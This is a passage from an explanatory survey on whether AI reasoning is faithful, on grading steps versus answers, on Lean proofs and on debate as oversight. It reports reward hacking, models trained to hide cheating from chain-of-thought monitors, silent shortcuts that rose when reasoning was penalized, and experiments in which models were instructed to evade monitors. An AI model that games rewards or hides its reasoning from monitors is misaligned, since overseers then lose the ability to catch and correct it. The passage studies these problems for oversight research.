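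Adding a mistake can give an ambiguous result. If the model still answers 69 after someone changes the line to 59, it may not have used the line, or it may have detected and corrected the error.

### Are correct answers more faithfully explained?

If faithful reasoning usually came with correct answers, an evaluator could use one as a rough guide to the other. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, had two experts label the reasoning of four models on questions about logic, maths, biology and common misconceptions:

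| Final answer | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 | 77% |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 | 48% |

In this dataset, correct answers had faithful reasoning more often than incorrect ones, but using correctness as a stand-in for faithfulness would still misclassify 374 of the 1,183 cases (32%). Judging models' faithfulness by their overall accuracy could also mislead. On one set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B (88.6% against 75.3%) but had a higher share of unfaithful reasoning (26% against 22%).

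The labels may also exaggerate the link. The annotators couldn't observe the models' computation, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. They based about 58% of the unfaithful labels on breaks in the logic, which are also likely to cause wrong answers, and most of the rest on signs that the model had started from the answer. Labels based on reading the text also resemble the plausibility judgments that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

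Shen and colleagues then compared 11 automatic detectors with the human labels. An LLM judge that assessed the reasoning as a whole generally did best. In 14 of 16 comparisons, it beat a judge that looked for errors in each step. This fits the researchers' view that mistaken reasoning can still be faithful. Detectors that added mistakes to the reasoning were much less consistent, with F1 scores from 0.15 to 0.67. They did best on maths, where the answer tends to depend on every step. In other subjects, the altered step often didn't matter.

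The LLM judge had an advantage, though, because it read the same text as the annotators and could look for the same signs. Adding mistakes to the reasoning tests whether the answer depends on it. When that test disagrees with the human label, the label may be wrong.

#### Measuring which steps the model uses

A paper from November 2026 takes a different approach. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the steps that logically support an answer with the steps that actually affect the model's predictions. A language model first maps the reasoning, recording which earlier steps each step needs. The researchers then measure how much the answering model's predictions change as it gets more of the earlier text:

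Unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D₂ is the effect of adding the supporting steps to the problem. D₁ is the further effect of adding all the other earlier steps. Those other steps shouldn't matter if the written reasoning is an accurate record of what the model uses.

Suppose a model has to decide whether the bridge is older than the town's trams. It writes that the bridge opened in 1931, that it replaced a ferry, and that the first tram ran in 1935. Only the two dates support the answer. If the dates together have an effect of 3 on the model's prediction and the ferry statement has an effect of 1, the unfaithfulness of the answer is 1/4. The researchers calculate one score for the final answer and another for the reasoning as a whole.

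Researchers tested the measure by giving a model its own earlier answer, telling it that an expert considered the answer correct, and instructing it not to reveal that it had this information. Unfaithfulness at the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, a set of maths problems, and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the harder Omni-MATH-2. The measure seems to detect hidden influence, although the increases are small in absolute terms.

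The researchers then looked for a link with correctness in five open models, on the two sets of maths problems and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts. They found no consistently clear association. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-30B:

| Question set | Link for the whole reasoning | Link for the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 0.15 | −0.12 |
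| 2WikiMultiHopQA | −0.18 | 0.25 |

Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher unfaithfulness score than a randomly chosen correct one, minus the probability that it has a lower score. A positive figure means that wrong answers tended to have less faithful reasoning. The figures are all fairly small, and their sign depends on both the question set and the part of the response.

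Unfaithfulness scores at the final answer tended to be higher when the model was more uncertain about the words of its answer, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across the models and question sets. So the lack of correlation between the scores and correctness isn't simply because the measure is too noisy to correlate with anything.

The finding applies to this kind of faithfulness. The score compares two shares of the model's dependence on its own text, so an answer that hardly depended on the text could still score well. The largest of the five models had 30 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model probably has. The results also rely on a language model to map the logic correctly. Even so, the disagreement with the human labels means that the apparent link between faithfulness and correctness can depend on how someone measures faithfulness.

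A training experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a smaller Qwen model on its own responses, keeping only those with correct answers. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 75.7% to 78.2%, while the unfaithfulness of its reasoning rose slightly, from 17.3% to 19.8%. On Omni-MATH-2, accuracy rose by a similar amount and unfaithfulness stayed at about 22%. Rewarding correct answers did not make the reasoning more faithful, and Khan and Bhuyan found the same for citations.

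### What a monitor needs from the reasoning

Developers also read reasoning to catch misbehaviour, usually with a second model as the monitor. A common target is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Suppose a coding agent writes, "The tests only compare the output file, so I'll copy the expected values into it." Even if the agent is wrong about the tests and the trick fails, the monitor can still detect that it planned to cheat. If the agent had written only true statements about the code and left out the plan, its reasoning would not have helped the monitor detect the cheating.

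OpenAI's *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes monitorability as depending on both the monitor and the agent. A better monitor may notice a plan that a weaker one would miss in the same text. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test, based on interventions, the agent's process and properties of the outcome. For example, a monitor might have to work out whether a hint influenced the agent, which line of reasoning the agent followed, or whether it cheated.

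This requirement is weaker than full process faithfulness in one way, since the reasoning can leave out or garble anything that has no bearing on safety. But it's still easy to fail. Young cites work by Meek and colleagues showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor.

There is good evidence that reading a model's reasoning can help detect bad behavior. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., 2025) gives an example of a leading model whose reasoning revealed that it was reward hacking when it was supposed to be fixing a code repository. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Baker and colleagues found that a monitor given the reasoning could be far more accurate than one given only the agent's actions. The risk of missing bad behavior is greatest when the actions look innocent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make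 bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

#### How much hint tests reveal about monitoring

On a pessimistic reading of the hint tests, a monitor reading a model's reasoning might miss three-quarters of the influences that matter, if Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only a quarter of the hints that changed its answers.

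Two replies from 2025, one from the evaluation group METR and one by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, dispute that step. A hint gives away the answer, so the model can use it without writing anything down. But the model may be unable to carry out a complicated plan without working through it in text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarizes the point by saying that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

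Emmons and colleagues tested this by giving models instructions for hiding their reasoning from a monitor. Another model read transcripts of earlier attempts and improved the instructions. Even with this help, the models struggled to evade the monitors. METR (2025) got similar results in a replication that used the best of the resulting instructions on Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with five models as monitors.

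The reply seems right that hint tests are good evidence that a model can leave a simple influence out of its written reasoning, but weak evidence that it could hide a long piece of work. Many harmful influences are simple, though. A model that recommends one drug over another because the user seems to favour it has no more to work out than one that recommends it on the evidence. The hint tests are the more relevant result for a bias like that.

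The reply also depends on which tasks a model can do without writing, and that changes as models improve. Grade-school maths once required written steps, but Mehta's results suggest that recent models can often do it without them. Reasoning also doesn't have to take place in text, and a monitor can't read steps that a model doesn't write. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra would use a technique called "recurrent depth" to do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written thoughts.

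In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to deliberately shape what they write in their reasoning. There are exceptions. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

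### When training penalizes the reasoning

A developer who sees a model planning to cheat may want to train it to stop writing such plans, but this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

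According to the passages Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training. The 61% is the fall in the frequency of words related to hacking. The run was small and "not part of any production model", so these figures aren't about the released Gemini 4 Argon.

That fall therefore doesn't mean that admitted hacks dropped by 61%. If the total number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the signs in the solutions, from 100 to 126, silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46 and admitted ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Admitted hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones would have quadrupled. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

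Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first one. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. Baker and colleagues had similarly found in 2025 that direct pressure on the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

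Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough to keep it accurate, however. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on experiments in toy environments, describes models that lost reward for mentioning in their output that they had cheated. They also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, even though training did not penalize the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* attributes a similar effect to a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. A model trained with that penalty learned to cheat while its reasoning described actually solving the problem.

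Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. According to *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, earlier findings on whether it makes reasoning harder to monitor were inconsistent. A developer therefore has to measure how each round of training affected its own model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends comparing faithfulness scores from before and after the later stages of training, using hint tests, rewording tests, and tests that alter or remove the reasoning. It found that, as of November 2026, no leading developer reported a full set of these comparisons. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness results, but they test and report faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include such results in its safety reports. Outsiders can do some of this testing, as Mayne and colleagues did with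 18 leading models.

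## Right answers from invalid steps, and formal proof

A model's written reasoning is also an argument, and a reader can check whether its steps support its conclusion without knowing whether the model used them. Suppose a bridge has 12 spans of 25 metres and a 40-metre ramp, and someone asks for the total length. A model writes:

12 × 25 = 290

290 + 40 = 340

Both lines are wrong, since 12 × 25 is 300 and 290 + 40 is 330. But the multiplication loses 10 metres and the addition gains 10, so the model's answer of 340 metres is right.

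### Grading the answer or grading the steps

*Outcome grading* compares only the final answer with a known correct one, so the bridge solution gets full marks. The same solution fails at its first line under *process grading*, which checks each step. Software can easily compare two numbers, but checking a step requires a person or another model that can follow the argument.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared these two kinds of feedback for training a model on grade-school maths. One version learned from whether its final answers were right, and another imitated solutions written by people. They got similar shares of the problems wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when people read the solutions with right answers, they found mistakes in 19.8% of the first version's and 11.4% of the second's. These mistake rates are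 rough, since the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree on a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions. Surprisingly, when these models were trained only on whether final answers were right, their scores matched people's labels for individual steps more closely than they matched the final-answer labels. That may be because a wrong step in a short problem usually leads to a wrong answer. The researchers warned that the effect might be specific to their dataset.

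Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to harder maths problems. They used these to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. If one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.06.

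The researchers tested the reward model trained on step labels on exam questions published after they had collected the training data. When it chose the best of 100 attempts at each question, 72.9% of its choices had the right answer, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models' training sets weren't comparable, but training on step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. Both percentages count right final answers, so they show that checking steps helps to find right answers, but they don't measure how often the chosen solutions were sound.

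Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes an earlier method, Math-Shepherd, that grades a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. This method still partly grades outcomes, because a wrong step can score well if later steps tend to make up for it. *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

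### How often right answers have flawed solutions

Three studies had experts read solutions in full. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1 on problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 146 competition problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists labelled most of the solutions, two models debated the labels for all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements.

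| Study | Right final answers | Share of those with a flawed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 31% to 63%, depending on the model | 86% to 100% |
| Guo and colleagues | 80% | 50% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 65% | 16% |

Newer models probably reason better, but the studies also count different things as flaws. In one of Mahdavi and colleagues' examples, a problem asks for all functions that satisfy an equation. The model notes that f(x) = kx works and gives it as the answer, without showing that no other function does. Everything it wrote is true, but its argument doesn't support the answer. Mahdavi and colleagues would not accept that as a correct solution, and Guo and colleagues also count guesses and logical gaps as errors. Yeadon and colleagues count only false statements, not missing proofs.

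Most of the false statements that Yeadon and colleagues found did little harm. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained a false step. In eight, the model made the mistake while exploring an idea or later repaired it. Seven had mistakes in side remarks, and seven had calculation errors that didn't affect the requested answer. Only two had a real failure in the argument for the answer. One of those questions asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

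*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts flawed solutions with right answers into six types. One type is numerical coincidence, as when someone simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6s and gets the correct answer, 1/4. Another is the "miracle step", where the derivation breaks down and the right answer then appears without justification.

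To find out where miracle steps come from, the researchers made a small model answer without any reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the right one for 83% of the problems where the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where its solutions had other flaws. The model had probably memorised some of the answers. The researchers also tested larger models on 32 questions, picked because the small model's right answers to them had all come from flawed solutions. GPT-5's solutions were also flawed for 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini's for 12 of 25.

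#### Checking steps with the answer in view

Yeadon and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether giving a monitor the correct answer makes it better at checking reasoning. Eight models looked for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the answer. Having the answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points, but it gave no clear improvement on the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step.

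The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false answers. When the monitors were told that a solution's own wrong answer was correct, the share of these solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. In 177 cases, a monitor without an answer to compare had found the exact step where the reasoning first went wrong. In 98 of those cases, it passed the same solution once it was told that the conclusion was right.

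Conversely, when the supplied answer was false and contradicted a sound solution, the share of solutions that monitors flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. So a process grader that can see the answer key is partly grading the outcome, and errors in the key can make it misjudge the steps. The researchers judged that 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely had a faulty reference answer.

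### Steps that go beyond the source

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) applied process grading to questions about documents. Ten models reasoned step by step about passages in their input and were told to use nothing else. Three LLM judges labelled every step. For the test set, the researchers chose 437 solutions (2,044 steps) on which the judges disagreed. Two people then labelled each step independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

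Pham and colleagues call a step faithful if the passages support everything it adds, either directly or by valid deduction. This is source support applied to one step at a time, which they call "context faithfulness" to distinguish it from process faithfulness.

Of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This percentage leaves out solutions without an unfaithful step, so it isn't the share of right answers that had one. The researchers also chose solutions that were hard to judge, so the rate could differ in ordinary use.

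They describe two ways this can happen. In one, the model remembers a fact that happens to be right. One question was about the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team is based. The passages included the club's name, IF Brommapojkarna, but not the fact that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. The model added this from memory and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport. The added fact is true, but the passages don't support it, so the step is unfaithful even though the argument works for anyone who knows Stockholm.

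The other way to reach a right answer after an invalid step is self-correction. In one passage, a principle defines fraud as selling something you know to be defective while telling the buyer it is sound. Wilton sold a bicycle with bad brakes, knowing very little about its condition. The model first wrote that this fitted the principle, then noticed that Wilton may not have known about the brakes and chose the right answer. Its final argument doesn't use the mistake, whereas the bridge calculation gives the right answer only because it contains both errors.

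### When support guarantees truth

Formal proof is the strictest kind of process grading. A person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A program such as Lean then checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). For example, Lean would reject the step 12 × 25 = 290.

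A formal system is *sound* if its rules never lead from true statements to a false one. If its axioms are also true, then every step of a proof is true, including the conclusion, so support guarantees truth. Support from the tourist leaflet doesn't guarantee truth, because "it opened in 1932" follows from the leaflet but is false. The axioms are the source in a formal proof, and mathematicians have much better reason to trust them than a reader has to trust the leaflet.

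People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, and subtraction on them stops at zero, so Lean will accept a proof that 1931 − 2000 = 0. The proof is correct for this definition of subtraction, which differs from the ordinary one.

In December 2026, an internal Claude model at Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces, which are spaces with distances and angles that can have infinitely many dimensions. An operator moves the points of such a space according to a linear rule. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. The model found an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no.

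*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the auditors rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through three independent checking programs, which all accepted it. They found no placeholders for unproved steps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

The auditors also expanded every definition in the Lean statement and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already knew of counterexamples on some Banach spaces, which have distances but not necessarily angles. If the statement had been about Banach spaces in general, Lean could have accepted a correct proof that left the famous problem open.

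### True statements without a proof

A sound system with true axioms proves only true statements, but it does not prove all of them. Kurt Gödel showed this in his first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. In its modern form, the theorem covers any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Each such system has a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

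Gödel found a way to represent statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be about proofs. He then constructed a statement, G, that is true exactly when the formal system has no proof of G. Suppose the system proves only true statements. If it proved G, G would be false, so it can't prove G. G is therefore true. The denial of G is false, so the system can't prove that either.

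G is true but unsupported, like the designer's name, which the leaflet leaves out. A new edition of the leaflet could include the name, but adding G as an axiom only creates a new system with its own unprovable truth.

Whether a statement can be proved also depends on the system. Goodstein's theorem is about sequences of whole numbers that can grow enormously but always come back down to 0. It has a proof in standard set theory but none in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers.

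### When a wrong step matters

If a surveyor measures the bridge at 340 metres, the errors in the model's calculation don't matter to someone who only needs the length, but they do matter to someone who reuses the method. For a bridge with the same spans and a 60-metre ramp, a person who copied the model's 290 and added correctly would get 350 metres instead of 360. Similarly, crossing out the 3s in 13/34 gives 1/4, but the fraction is about 0.38.

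Even a sound proof can be hard to reuse. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof.

Rewarding right answers in training also reinforces whatever reasoning came before them, including any wrong steps. When Pham and colleagues rewarded a small model only for right answers, its answers improved, but the share of its steps that an LLM judge considered supported fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. When they also rewarded supported steps, that share rose to 74.6% and the answers improved further. The differences were much smaller for larger models.

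Mang and colleagues rewarded solutions for meeting criteria written for each problem, which reduced miracle steps by 71%. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 maths competition, the model solved 62.6% of them with sound reasoning at least once, up from 26.7% with outcome rewards. However, a model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can raise those scores without reasoning better.

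Finally, the steps affect how much a right answer should raise our trust in a model on new problems. A model that worked out the answer by a sound method may be able to use that method again, but if it remembered the answer and wrote a faulty derivation, its success is little evidence that it can solve a problem it has never seen. If nobody knows the answer to a new problem yet, checking the steps may be the only way to find a mistake.

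## Debate before a weaker judge

Lean can check a proof that is too long for anyone to read, but most answers aren't written in a formal language. A person or model has to judge them, and may know much less than the model that wrote them. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers before such a judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The aim is for the true answer to win, but the judge sees only the arguments and evidence the debaters present, and can directly assess only how well each side supports its answer.

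### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to train models more capable than themselves. The basic version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won, for instance by choosing the debater who said "the most useful true thing".
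5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, a user needs only an answer from step 2 and can skip the debate.

In one example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport or know about the express service, because each debater had a reason to mention what the other had left out. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, since that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

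A debate can stay short even when the full argument is enormous, because it follows only the points in dispute. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. She also has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime instead of checking a million numbers.

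In symbols, let H be the judge's verdict on a question q, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can be sure of winning if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

That is, she has some statement x that convinces the judge no matter what reply y Bob makes. Longer debates add more alternating steps. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters and enough steps, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. One such problem is working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides played perfectly.

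Real debaters and judges are imperfect, so the method depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater with a false answer will eventually have to say something that the opponent can show the judge is false. Honest answers would then win more often, and training would favour them. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test by experiment. They worry, for example, that people may keep a false belief even after hearing a good argument against it.

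The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images. The judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. An honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing real pixels from an image that the judge couldn't see. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time.

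The liar couldn't fake a pixel but could pick misleading ones. The successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, such as the claim that a 5 was an 8. The players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest player couldn't show the judge a gap where an 8 would have had a line.

### Stories that the judge can't read

To test debate with language, researchers needed debaters who knew more than the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let only the debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge then had to choose between two answers to a difficult question about the story, one of them wrong.

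The stories are fiction, so the "true" answer is the one that the question writer believed the whole story supports. The judge has to work out what the whole story supports from the parts that the debaters quote.

The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The judge could ask questions, estimated the probability of each answer after every round, and decided when to stop.

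The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of training a model on human approval, where the model may learn to say whatever persuades people.

With human experts, judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

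When GPT-4 played the experts, debate had no clear advantage. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at lying. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better debates from a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive. These are the results of both studies:

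| Study | Experts | Judges | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI | 76% | 54% |

In the study by Khan and colleagues, people judging without any help were right 60% of the time, and the AI judge was right 48% of the time. The human judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. In ordinary debates, they were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

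Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, asked whether debate also helps when nothing is hidden. They used nine sets of questions, including maths, logic and science, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. Debate generally beat consultancy. It also helped most of the judges when they couldn't see an article that the debaters had read, but giving them the article helped more.

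Debate helped less when the judge and debaters had the same information. It gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage over answering alone and gave Gemini 1.0 Pro no clear advantage. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering directly. Much of the benefit in the earlier studies therefore probably came from the evidence that debaters passed on, and less from their testing of each other's reasoning.

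### What a verified quotation proves

In all three studies, the judge could trust that quotations were real. Khan and colleagues had debaters mark their quotations, and software labelled a quotation as verified if those exact words appeared in the story. Without this check, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

The software confirms only that the words are in the text. The debater may have chosen them unfairly or cut them out of a sentence that means something else. Suppose the question is when a bridge opened to traffic, and the hidden text is a local history that contains this passage: "Many visitors believe that the bridge opened in 1932, because the mayor cut the ribbon that April. But traffic had been crossing since May 1931."

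The debater for 1932 quotes "the bridge opened in 1932" and "the mayor cut the ribbon that April". The software verifies both quotes, and a judge who sees nothing else will probably choose 1932. The opponent then quotes "Many visitors believe that the bridge opened in 1932" and "traffic had been crossing since May 1931". The judge can now see that the first debater took "the bridge opened in 1932" from a sentence about a common mistake, and has direct evidence for 1931.

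In a consultancy, nobody has a reason to supply the missing words. The judge could ask what comes just before the quotation, but a dishonest consultant could reply with another quotation about the ribbon. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average, which leaves plenty of opportunity to choose misleading quotations.

An honest debater can also fail to argue well for the correct answer. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed. Khan and colleagues found that weak arguments for the correct answer, usually with poorly chosen quotations, were the most common cause of wrong verdicts by their human judges.

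A debater can't use a quotation to prove that a source never mentions something. If one debater claims that the mayor opposed the bridge and the history never mentions any opposition, the other can point this out but has no passage to quote. The honest player in the digit experiment had the same problem with blank pixels.

Khan and colleagues also found that their AI judge did best with quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. When two opponents each choose the best passages for their side, the passages seem to be quite informative, and the arguments around them mostly help the debater who is wrong. Kenton and colleagues see this result as a reason for caution, because people supervising very capable models may not have a tool to verify the evidence.

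A genuine quotation can also come from a text that is wrong. If the hidden text were the tourist leaflet, both debaters could search it honestly and the judge would still choose 1932. To win with 1931, a debater would need to be able to introduce the archive page, and the judge would need a reason to trust it.

### True answers that the judge can't confirm

In the debate about counting primes, Bob won because he knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. But sometimes a debater knows that an argument is wrong and can't find the mistake.

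*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains this with an example from Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020. Let x be the product of two huge prime numbers. Alice falsely claims that x is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so she divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. One of her ten claims is false.

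Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that x isn't prime, so he knows that Alice has made a false claim somewhere. But the rules require him to pick the range that contains the factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find factors of numbers like this on an ordinary computer. If he guesses, he has one chance in ten of being right. Alice then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and after three rounds the chance that he has guessed right every time is only one in 1,000, so the true answer almost always loses even though both debaters know it is true.

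A judge who could follow Miller–Rabin wouldn't need the rest of the debate. Other questions may have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this *obfuscated arguments problem* also arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate. If Bob loses whenever he can't point to a mistake, Alice can win with false answers. But if he wins just by saying that a mistake exists, he can defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

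#### Giving probabilities to the parts

Their reply, *prover-estimator debate*, gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, and can also say how the claims are connected. In the example, he can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This fits his view that x isn't prime, and he doesn't have to know where the factor is.

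Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They break that claim down in the same way, until they reach one that a person can check. At that point Alice's reward is

reward = a × (v − p)

Here p is Bob's probability, and v is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. Alice sets a to +1 if she thinks p is too low, −1 if she thinks it is too high, and 0 if she thinks it is about right. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

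Suppose a person could check Alice's ten claims directly. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she picks one and says that Bob's 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. If all her claims were true and Bob had given one of them only a 20% chance, she could have picked that claim and gained 0.8.

Earlier rounds compare Bob's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its parts imply, so he can't hide an error by contradicting himself. If Bob keeps giving false probabilities, an honest Alice may lose points for a while. But rewards grow from round to round, so she can more than recover her losses once he has to be accurate or the person checks a claim.

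Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold his own on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has. For an honest Alice to win, two further assumptions have to hold. She must be able to answer correctly every smaller claim that comes up, and her argument must be *stable*, which means that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

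P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

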